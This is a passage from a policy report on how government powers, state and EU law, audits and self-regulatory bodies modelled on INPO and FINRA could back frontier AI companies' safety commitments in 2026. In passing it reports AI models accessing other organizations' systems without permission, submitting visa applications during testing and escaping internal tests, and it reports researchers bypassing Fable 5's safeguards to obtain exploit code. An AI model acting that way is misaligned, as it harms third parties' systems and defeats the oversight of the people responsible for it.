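2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
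4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. According to the accord, turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense, but the companies committed to them regardless.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. He warned people who misuse the models that "we are going to nab them", and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but that warning gives a company little reason to fear skipping an audit.

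An AI company's findings would go to its own board. INPO also reports to a company's board when the chief executive does not respond, but the insurer and other companies' chief executives learn its grades too, and NRC inspectors can read its evaluations. A board committee could still be effective if its members are willing to confront the chief executive, though the NRC's appeal to the board of Millstone's owner in 1995 achieved little.

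Five of the six companies that signed the 2026 accord had also signed the 2023 commitments, and those five averaged 71 percent in Wang and colleagues' study. Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that scored zero on protecting model weights. The sixth signer of the accord, xAI, made no commitments in 2023. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 commitments but not the 2026 accord.

### The deadlines set in December

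The accord had no deadlines at first. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that in October the administration's AI task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". According to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reported that this incident had prompted the task force's first action. The government was evidently willing to press the companies in public, at least after something had gone wrong.

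On December 3 the White House announced dates that the task force and all six companies had agreed on. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
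| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

The pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. A company can therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, before anyone has examined its controls. The utilities' pledge on training in the 1980s had a similar weakness, and INPO's president offered to name the utilities that fell behind. The AI companies could similarly publish their auditors' names and main conclusions.

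Outside certification in the chemical industry had no clear effect on emissions or accidents, which is a reason for caution about AI auditors. They might do better if they can examine a model before its release, when the company can still hold it back.

### Promises with and without a federal threat

In some ways, AI companies made more safety promises in 2026 than in 2023, even though the threat of federal rules had weakened. This suggests that fear of such rules is not the main reason they make these promises.

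| | White House commitments, 2023 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal rules | Looked likely, and an executive order followed within months | Looked unlikely, with the president opposed and Congress at an impasse |
| Subjects | Safety and security, plus watermarking, public reporting and research on harms to society | Mainly the control of dangerous models |
| Outside checks | Outsiders would help test models, but nobody would check whether companies kept their promises | An auditor hired by the company |
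| Dates | None | Set two months after signing |
| Record | Average score of 53 percent at the end of 2024 | First deadlines at the end of December 2026 |

The comparison is only suggestive, because much else had changed, probably most importantly the models. In 2023 the companies were mostly promising to prevent harms that had not happened yet. By the time of the accord, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. As with INPO's founding, it is hard to separate fear of another accident from fear of the government's response.

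Public concern and legal risk had also grown. Duball writes that safety worries had "reached a boiling point", partly because of these incidents. A class-action suit sought to hold OpenAI responsible for a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company might want an outside audit even if it expected no new regulation, because the audit might reassure investors and help the company defend itself in court.

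A company that spends months on extra testing may lose customers to a rival that does not, but it risks less if its rivals promise to do the same. Competition can therefore encourage companies to make promises together. Huang said after the signing that the developers were "moving together as one". The accord could help companies that already wanted more caution, provided each believes the others will keep their word. The auditors will do little to strengthen that belief if only the audited company sees their findings.

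The prospect of regulation had not disappeared either. California already had a law on frontier developers, and the companies could expect Trump to leave office in January 2029. The accord leaves open a future law, and Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. The companies may have been trying to head off legislation by a future Congress, as firms do in the model of Maxwell and colleagues. If so, Glachant's warning about signatures applies, and the 2026 signatures are weak evidence of what the companies will do.

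### Delays that no law required

Two companies made larger sacrifices in 2026 without a legal order. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic delayed a training run.

Fear of federal regulation poorly explains these decisions, since the president opposed new rules. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been the most vocal of the company heads in favor of slowing development, so he may have acted on his own views. Pressure from employees may also have mattered, because a company that ignores their safety concerns may lose people it can't easily replace. It may also lose customers if a model deceives them or goes beyond its task.

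The government may still have played some part. Both companies signed the accord that year, so they had a reason to look responsible to the White House. Lawsuits are also a legal threat, even if no regulator brings them.

OpenAI's delay was short, since it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Both companies were also among the leaders, and a company with a lead loses less by waiting than one trying to catch up.

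Months before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI ignored employees' security concerns while executives pushed for faster testing, according to a New York Times report based on company emails and cited by Duball. Companies usually announce their own delays, but the public tends to learn of a rushed test only from a leak or an accident, so the public record probably makes these companies look more cautious than they are.

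## Government powers that could stand behind AI commitments

OpenAI and Anthropic held back models in the autumn of 2026 without a legal order, but the federal government had shown in June that it could force a company to withdraw a model within hours. No US agency licenses frontier AI models as the NRC licenses reactors. Companies face three new state laws, the European Union's AI Act and several federal powers that Congress created for other purposes.

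The five tests of a credible threat apply to these powers with one change. AI companies have no equivalent of INPO to obey, so the fifth test becomes whether keeping a voluntary commitment makes government action less likely.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
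| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

New York had opened registration for developers by November 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

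California's law does the most to support voluntary commitments, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a fine. The companies that promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish such frameworks now have a legal reason to follow them. But each company writes its own framework and may weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification. A company that expects to miss its standard can therefore lower it first, though this would hurt its reputation somewhat.

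The power clearly exists, and it is easy to use because a state attorney general can use it without taking a product away from anyone. A company that keeps its promise also directly lowers its risk of a fine. The state laws are weaker on the other tests. No state stations inspectors at an AI company, so officials depend on what companies report and on employees who come forward. Companies also have little past enforcement to judge by, since the oldest of the three laws is less than a year old.

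Outside checks on AI developers may improve under two more laws that California enacted in September 2026, one to certify independent AI evaluators and one to register AI auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The same roundup describes Florida's attempt to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If Florida succeeded, it would have a much stronger power over OpenAI than a fine.

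### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, began in August 2025. Every provider must document its models. Providers of the most powerful ones must also test them, reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act lets the European Commission enforce these duties from August 2, 2026, but models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

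A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a company can meet its duties under the EU AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign has to show the European Commission that it complies in some other way. Similarly, INPO accreditation is one way for a utility to comply with the NRC's training rule, which gave utilities a lasting reason to support a private program. The code may give AI companies a lasting reason to support safety work.

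The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. If a company offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make that offer binding, much as the NRC does with a confirmatory order.

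On paper, the EU's powers do well on most of the tests. The main doubt is whether companies expect the Commission to use the strongest ones. Withdrawing a leading model would take a tool away from European businesses and could start a dispute with Washington, so the Commission would probably try almost anything else first. The Act also gives the Commission less control over a model that a company keeps for its own use in California.

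### How large the fines are

The state fines are tiny compared with the leading companies' revenue. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and the RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to the Wall Street Journal, which works out to about $5.7 million an hour.

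| Event | Cost | Time OpenAI takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum state fine for a first violation | $1 million | About 10 minutes |
| Maximum New York fine for a later violation | $3 million | About half an hour |
| Maximum EU fine, at 3 percent of revenue | $1.5 billion | About 11 days |
| All products offline for 18 days | About $2.5 billion | 18 days |

The EU fine would be lower in practice, because the Commission would calculate it from the previous year's revenue and OpenAI has grown quickly. A state could also find several violations at once, but even 20 at $1 million each would cost OpenAI less than four hours of revenue.

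The NRC's fines are small too, but the agency can also keep a reactor closed. The state laws give officials no equivalent power. Enforcing those laws may still embarrass an AI company, and a finding that it broke its own safety framework could help people who sue it.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that only selected partners could use. On June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter barring foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

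The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, prompting the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but other researchers could repeat the comparison.

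The two sides settled the matter over 18 days:

1. Anthropic studied the report with Amazon and the government, and trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also stopped more harmless coding requests.
2. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards. By Anthropic's account, it agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.
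3. On June 26 the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again.
4. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, after Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

Anthropic promised to give government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models, to tell officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, and to set aside computing power for government tests. It had already done some of this. The sequence resembles the one at Millstone, where the owner had to satisfy the NRC before restarting the plant. But the NRC set its main conditions for Millstone in public orders and its commissioners met to consider a restart, while the Commerce Department and Anthropic negotiated in private.

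### Whether the order was legal

The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to notify one company privately that it now needs a license to export something. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the Anthropic order as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

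Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the order's legal basis "novel and uncertain". The rule the department cited concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the order covered all foreign nationals. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States can count as an export if the exporter "releases" it. But Fable 5's users see only its answers, not its weights or code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

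The government could answer that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself warned about this practice. But in the similar case of software, existing regulations don't treat a program as released just because someone could laboriously reconstruct its source code.

Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether the order was lawful. That uncertainty mattered little, because Anthropic complied within hours, and a company whose new model is offline loses customers long before a judge rules.

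### How the export power does on the tests

The export power's greatest strength is speed. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department bureau that issued the letter, told a House committee that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. The department also has some ability to detect failures, since CAISI tests models. In this case, though, the first warning came from Amazon. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call".

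Using the power has drawbacks for the government. Five Democratic senators warned in a letter to the administration that customers who cannot rely on American models may turn to Chinese ones, and noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the order. Sen. Mark Warner's office published the letter in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). An official who feared losing customers to Chinese labs would hesitate to repeat the order, as the NRC has hesitated to close running plants.

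Kessler nevertheless wanted companies to expect it. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily for review, Kessler made an unusually plain threat, saying that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

The fifth test is harder for the export power to pass. Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the US government, Britain's AI security institute and private groups, which together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. The order still came three days after release. A company that sees a cooperative rival lose its product so suddenly may conclude that cooperation offers little protection, or that it should cooperate more. OpenAI's behavior two weeks later suggests that it drew the second conclusion.

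### OpenAI's limited release

In late June the White House asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and gave about 20 companies access on June 26. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved these companies, while OpenAI said only that it had shared their names with the government.

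The White House cleared a general release after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives, and the company scheduled the launch for July 9. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) quotes OpenAI as objecting to this kind of review becoming a "long-term default". OpenAI still accepted the review, just after the government had shut down a rival's model, and the theory of a credible threat predicts this behavior.

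OpenAI might have agreed anyway. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met with the White House in early June, before the order against Anthropic. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its restriction as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. The delay was also short, so accepting it did the company much less harm than a fight with the White House might have.

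### A voluntary review with an export threat behind it

An executive order of June 2, 2026 directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary review in which companies could show the government a new model up to 30 days before releasing it. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The Hoover Institution describes it as a scaled-back version of a draft that President Trump withdrew.

Several analysts think the review has become compulsory in practice. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only", and Conner (2026) also calls it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*. *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, from the newsletter hightechir, describes two pressures on companies to take part. The government helps choose the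 partners who get early access to a model, which gives participating companies a commercial advantage. It also keeps the benchmark for covered models classified, so a company has to take part to learn whether its model is covered. The newsletter quotes the Council on Foreign Relations, a research group, which expects the companies to join "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later".

Companies have good reasons to take part in the review, but one that skipped it would break no law, whereas a utility that started a reactor without a license would. The details of the review were still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so a company that hasn't seen them can't be sure what would satisfy the government, and outsiders can't check whether the government treats rivals alike.

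### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon used a different power against Anthropic by designating it a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a supplier's products out of military work. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions.

Two courts then reached opposite results under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 an appeals court upheld the other version by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according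 to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The designation fails the fifth test outright because the government used it to punish a company for insisting on a safety limit. Other companies could conclude that a strict policy on how customers use their models may lose them government business. The majority's reasoning adds to the problem, because a company needs influence over its models to correct a dangerous fault in one.

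### Powers meant for other purposes

A power that Congress created for another purpose can support a safety promise if both address the same danger. The export order concerned hacking, which threatens both national security and ordinary users, and Anthropic responded with better safeguards and more government testing. A company that has promised to test its models for hacking ability has good reason to keep that promise while the Commerce Department can issue such orders.

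The export power is much less useful for enforcing other promises. A company could fail to hire the auditor or form the board committee called for in the September accord without giving any foreigner access to anything. Export controls would also be of little use against a model that escapes during internal tests in the United States, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

Officials can also use such powers for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as a quarrel with a company's chief executive. A manager who suspects this will try to please the officials, which may not make the models safer. The NRC can come under political pressure too, but it must tie its orders to safety or compliance, and companies can look up most of its rules beforehand. The five senators asked the administration for similar protections, including criteria for imposing and lifting restrictions and a way for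 companies to appeal. They also asked whether officials had used the prospect of export controls to get informal changes to models.

### Bills in Congress

The threat of new federal rules for the whole industry was weak in late 2026. On September 29, the day the companies signed the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill mandating safety reviews. A single objection defeats such a request, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, the Senate had blocked a similar attempt by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, to advance a "kill switch" bill (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026).

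These defeats don't show how a full vote would have gone. But *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found that senators expected none of three leading AI bills to move. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that bipartisan talks had also stalled by the end of September. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

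The proposals differ in how much power they would give the government:

- A draft from Senate negotiators would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports.
- Warner's Secure AI Development Act, which Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) describes, would require government testing of the most advanced models before deployment.
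- A bill that the law firm King & Spalding analyzed would make companies hand over a model's weights and the software needed to run it, but they could release the model before the government had finished testing.
- A draft that Anthropic circulated, which Politico published in October, would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Anthropic's draft would require an AI regulator to convince a judge of an imminent catastrophe before it could act, a much stricter requirement than the NRC faces. The NRC can close an unsafe plant without a judge's permission, yet it hesitated to close Davis-Besse. An AI regulator under the draft's rule would probably act even more rarely.

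The accord itself might become binding. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported in September that the administration was considering turning it into laws or regulations. That seems unlikely given the president's statements. Lau and colleagues report that he had dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" earlier that month and promised not to hinder the industry's growth. His adviser David Sacks treated the accord as settling the matter, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

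Even a weak threat can lead companies to make easy improvements, so the prospect of a federal law may be one reason they agreed to hire auditors. But some companies would partly welcome such a law. Anthropic has called for "strong regulation" that applies equally to every frontier developer, which would also bind its less careful rivals.

### Efforts to override state laws

Congress could also remove an existing threat, state regulation. After Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, the administration urged Congress in March 2026 to set a single national standard. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) describes how states kept legislating. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state law, and it has contested every federal attempt to do so since the December order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group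 EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Congress has the power to override state AI laws. In June, six House members from both parties released a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, 2026). The draft from Senate negotiators and Anthropic's draft would also override at least some state laws. Anthropic said its wording was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

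Overriding state AI laws could weaken the pressure on companies, depending on what replaced them. Senate negotiators would replace fines of about $1 million with a federal power to block a model, a much stronger threat. A law that only suspended state rules for three years would leave companies with fewer legal reasons to keep their promises while their models may improve a great deal. Even before Congress acts, a company that expects it to override SB 53 has less reason to spend heavily on complying with that law.

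### The nearest equivalent to an operating license

| | NRC | Export controls | EU AI Act | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission needed to begin | Yes, a license | Only after a letter | No | No |
| Power to stop use | Yes | Yes, for foreign nationals | Yes, within the EU | No |
| Outside inspection | Resident inspectors and visiting teams | Tests by CAISI | Evaluations by the Commission | Yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 |
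| Known conditions for resuming | Usually, in letters and orders | No | Yes, in the Commission's decision | Not applicable |

The export controls are the closest to an operating license in practice. When the government used them, they stopped a product at once, and the company had to satisfy officials before it could resume. The EU AI Act is the closest in law, because its purpose includes safety and it names the agency, the duties and the penalties, but the Commission has not yet shown that it would withdraw a leading model.

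None of these powers requires every frontier company to get permission before releasing a model. The NRC can withhold consent, and the company bears the cost of waiting. An AI regulator usually has to act after the release, when it must take a product away from people who already use it. If the company has published the model's weights, the regulator may be too late, because nobody can recall every copy.

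A reactor's operating license covers everything the reactor does, but requiring permission to release an AI model would not cover tests before release, where some of the worst AI incidents of 2026 happened. To catch such problems, a regulator would need people inside the companies, like the NRC's resident inspectors at every nuclear plant. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to give outside evaluators that kind of embedded access to their systems, according to Lau and colleagues. But the evaluators would be there by invitation and, unlike the NRC's inspectors, would not have the backing of an agency that could order a halt.

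### Liability and the fear of a disaster

Perhaps AI companies need no regulator behind their promises, because a disaster would ruin them anyway. Utilities had a similar fear after Three Mile Island, and it may have influenced their decision to create INPO as much as the NRC did. Courts can award damages without waiting for Congress or the president, and damages, unlike a $1 million fine, can grow with the harm. Lawsuits can also cover accidents during internal testing that export controls would miss.

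Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that private bodies authorized by the government certify AI developers. Certified companies would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models, so the plan can attract companies only if they take the risk of such lawsuits seriously. Basu reports that Altman delayed OpenAI's sale of shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions", which gives some reason to think that developers take safety failures seriously.

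Liability works less well for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. In September, OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. If one of its models caused $5 trillion in damage, the company could pay for at most 28 percent, and its owners would have too little reason to prevent the rest. Victims would also have to prove that the model caused their losses, which may be difficult if a criminal used it. The executives who took the risk might also have left by then, as the managers at Millstone could hope to do.

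Lawsuits can even discourage caution. After Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to slow down, four subscribers filed a proposed class action accusing them, Google and xAI of breaking antitrust law by coordinating the slowdown. A utility that helps INPO press a weak member to improve does not normally have to fear a customer lawsuit over the delay.

Fear of disaster therefore probably supports some promises better than others. A company that has just seen its models break into someone else's systems has plenty of reason to improve its tests, whatever the government does. It has less reason to pay for protection against a rare catastrophe that nobody has yet experienced. TEPCO, for example, knew that a tsunami could cut off all power at Fukushima Daiichi but put off the expense of protecting against one.

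## Policy studies that reason from nuclear power to AI

Comparing an AI company with the owner of Fukushima Daiichi is an argument by analogy, as is much of the policy writing on AI. A typical argument about INPO is that utilities made their plants safer through a private body, that AI companies resemble utilities in some ways, and that a similar body would therefore make AI safer. This works only if AI shares whatever made INPO effective. If the NRC's power over plants was part of the reason, an AI version of INPO would need a similar regulator behind it.

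### What an analogy can prove

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and sorted them into four groups. Three groups deal with the early history of the atomic bomb, strategy between rival powers, and international agreements. Only the fourth deals with domestic safety rules like those for power plants. Hatz found this group quite optimistic that AI regulation can build on methods that worked elsewhere.

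Critics of the nuclear analogy object that AI is software with uses across the economy, that it changes quickly and that people disagree about its dangers. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ, because it can supply concepts, warn of what won't work or get people to take bold proposals seriously. But Hatz also says that moving an institution from one industry to another requires a much closer resemblance, so a proposal for an "INPO for AI" needs one.

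Some of the reviewed works also include the caveat that nuclear history is a single case, which limits what anyone can learn from it. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing several industries, though they then have to choose which ones.

### Voluntary programs and security rules in other industries

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) chose aviation and nuclear power as case studies because human safety is paramount in both and industry groups have been key to improving it. They drew four lessons from each industry, using regulatory documents, expert assessments, industry reports, incident statistics and case histories. They concluded that voluntary programs can play an important role in AI by using companies' own expertise, without burdening them too much. Five of their recommendations are for industry groups such as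 the Frontier Model Forum and the other two are for national regulators, so they evidently expect governments to play a part too.

Voluntary programs went well in both aviation and nuclear power, so choosing these industries favors a hopeful conclusion about AI. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program, which did not reduce its members' pollution, would have supported a different conclusion. A federal agency licenses operators in both aviation and nuclear power, so the two cases offer no evidence of what a voluntary program achieves without such an agency.

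In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a report from the research organization RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven US systems for getting companies to adopt security standards, in industries that include nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They also interviewed experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. The report mainly covers protecting AI systems from theft, misuse and tampering, rather than safety as a whole.

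They found that such a system needs capable leadership, clear requirements, a way to check compliance and a way to enforce it. Where any of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more common. INPO has the first three itself but relies on others, including the insurer and perhaps the NRC, for much of its enforcement.

Mitch and colleagues then sketched four arrangements for AI and rated each one.

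| Arrangement | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government sets and enforces standards | High | High | High |
| Government buys only from developers it has authorized | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| An industry body certifies developers | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Companies regulate themselves and cooperate with government | Low | Low | Low |

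These ratings are judgments about systems that do not yet exist. Industry certification scores poorly on compliance because a company that refuses it risks little except its reputation. But the researchers thought companies might follow rules more sincerely if they had helped write them. The researchers would base the choice on how dangerous AI is, with government standards for catastrophic risks and lighter arrangements for smaller ones.

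None of the four matches INPO's situation, in which a private body inspects companies that a separate regulator can shut down. The industry body in the table is more like INPO without the NRC. Its rating is low, as expected if the NRC matters, but the rating isn't evidence that the NRC matters because it comes from the same kind of reasoning about incentives.

### A FINRA for frontier AI

In the summer of 2026 a model from finance attracted more support than INPO's. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers, who pay for it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI on July 14. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes how it would develop:

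1. The body sets benchmarks, and any company whose model reaches them counts as a frontier lab.
2. Labs voluntarily share these models up to 30 days before release.
3. The body works with federal agencies and national laboratories to test the models for dangers such as hacking ability, biological threats and deception.
4. Once the tests prove reliable, every frontier model has to pass them before companies can deploy it in the US market, wherever it comes from.

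Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called for a U.S.-led global AI watchdog. Industry would provide most of its money, and independent technical experts would sit on its board. If the danger became serious enough, the watchdog could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs. Hassabis wanted it running within months, ideally "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

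The administration was working on a similar plan, which would create an independent AI regulator that reports to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it in July. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that President Trump had not yet seen the plan and it was unclear who would pay for the regulator or what it would test.

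Hassabis's proposal followed complaints from Silicon Valley about the government's improvised restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in June. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all praised it, which fits the theory that companies accept more oversight when they fear something worse. But Anthropic's Dario Amodei, whose company had suffered most from the restrictions, wanted a stronger regulator than Hassabis did. He called for a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can with aircraft, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

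Federal officials circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory body, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that it went no further. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the companies signed the White House accord in September, the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. The accord has each company hire its own auditor, so it does not create the common body that Hassabis wanted in place by the end of the year.

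### Legal authority in FINRA and INPO

FINRA and INPO are both private, industry-funded bodies, but they get companies to comply in different ways. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) sets out FINRA's powers.

| | FINRA | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Mandatory | Voluntary, though the insurer expects it |
| Force of its rules | Binding in law | None in law |
| Government's role | The SEC approves its rules and can change them | The NRC can read its evaluations |
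| Board | 12 public members and 10 from industry | Mostly from the companies it inspects |
| If a company resists | FINRA penalizes it, and it can appeal to the SEC and then a federal court | INPO goes to its chief executive and board, and can suspend its membership |

Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, points out that no law or executive order created INPO. FINRA can punish stockbrokers who don't respect it, but INPO has to persuade its members or rely on someone else's power. FINRA's record is therefore poor evidence that a voluntary AI body would work.

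Hassabis's plan would create a voluntary body like INPO and later make it mandatory, like FINRA. At first, companies could legally refuse to share a model with the body, and no agency like the NRC would back it. Making participation mandatory would require an act of Congress. Thomas also considers legislation essential, but suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act in the meantime to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust law. The government could then refuse to buy from companies that ignored the agreed standards.

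A self-regulatory body working under a statute would still need a threat behind it. Thomas expects such a body to write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop, unless it knows that its supervisor will write the next set. The SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules. The federal energy regulator can order the electricity industry's reliability body to propose a standard on a particular subject, but according to Thomas it cannot impose consequences for an inadequate one. Thomas would give an AI supervisor the power to request a rule by a deadline, to write the rule itself if the response was inadequate, and to punish companies directly. These powers would put into law the threat of replacement that INPO has faced only informally.

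### Who pays and who supervises

Thomas, writing for the legal website Lawfare, found enforcement the least developed part of the proposals, because they do not explain who would check compliance or what would happen when a company disputed a finding. The SEC has long experience supervising private bodies, but it lacks the expertise and security clearances to test models for biological or hacking dangers. Thomas proposes building the supervisor around CAISI, the Commerce Department center that already tests models.

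In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy worry most about independence. They compare AI companies that fund their own evaluators to the securities issuers that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. They would use industry money for shared testing equipment but not for writing the standards. Companies currently decide what evaluators may see, so Nguyen and colleagues want any funding agreement to guarantee access too. A body with early access to every lab's models would also be a prime target for spies.

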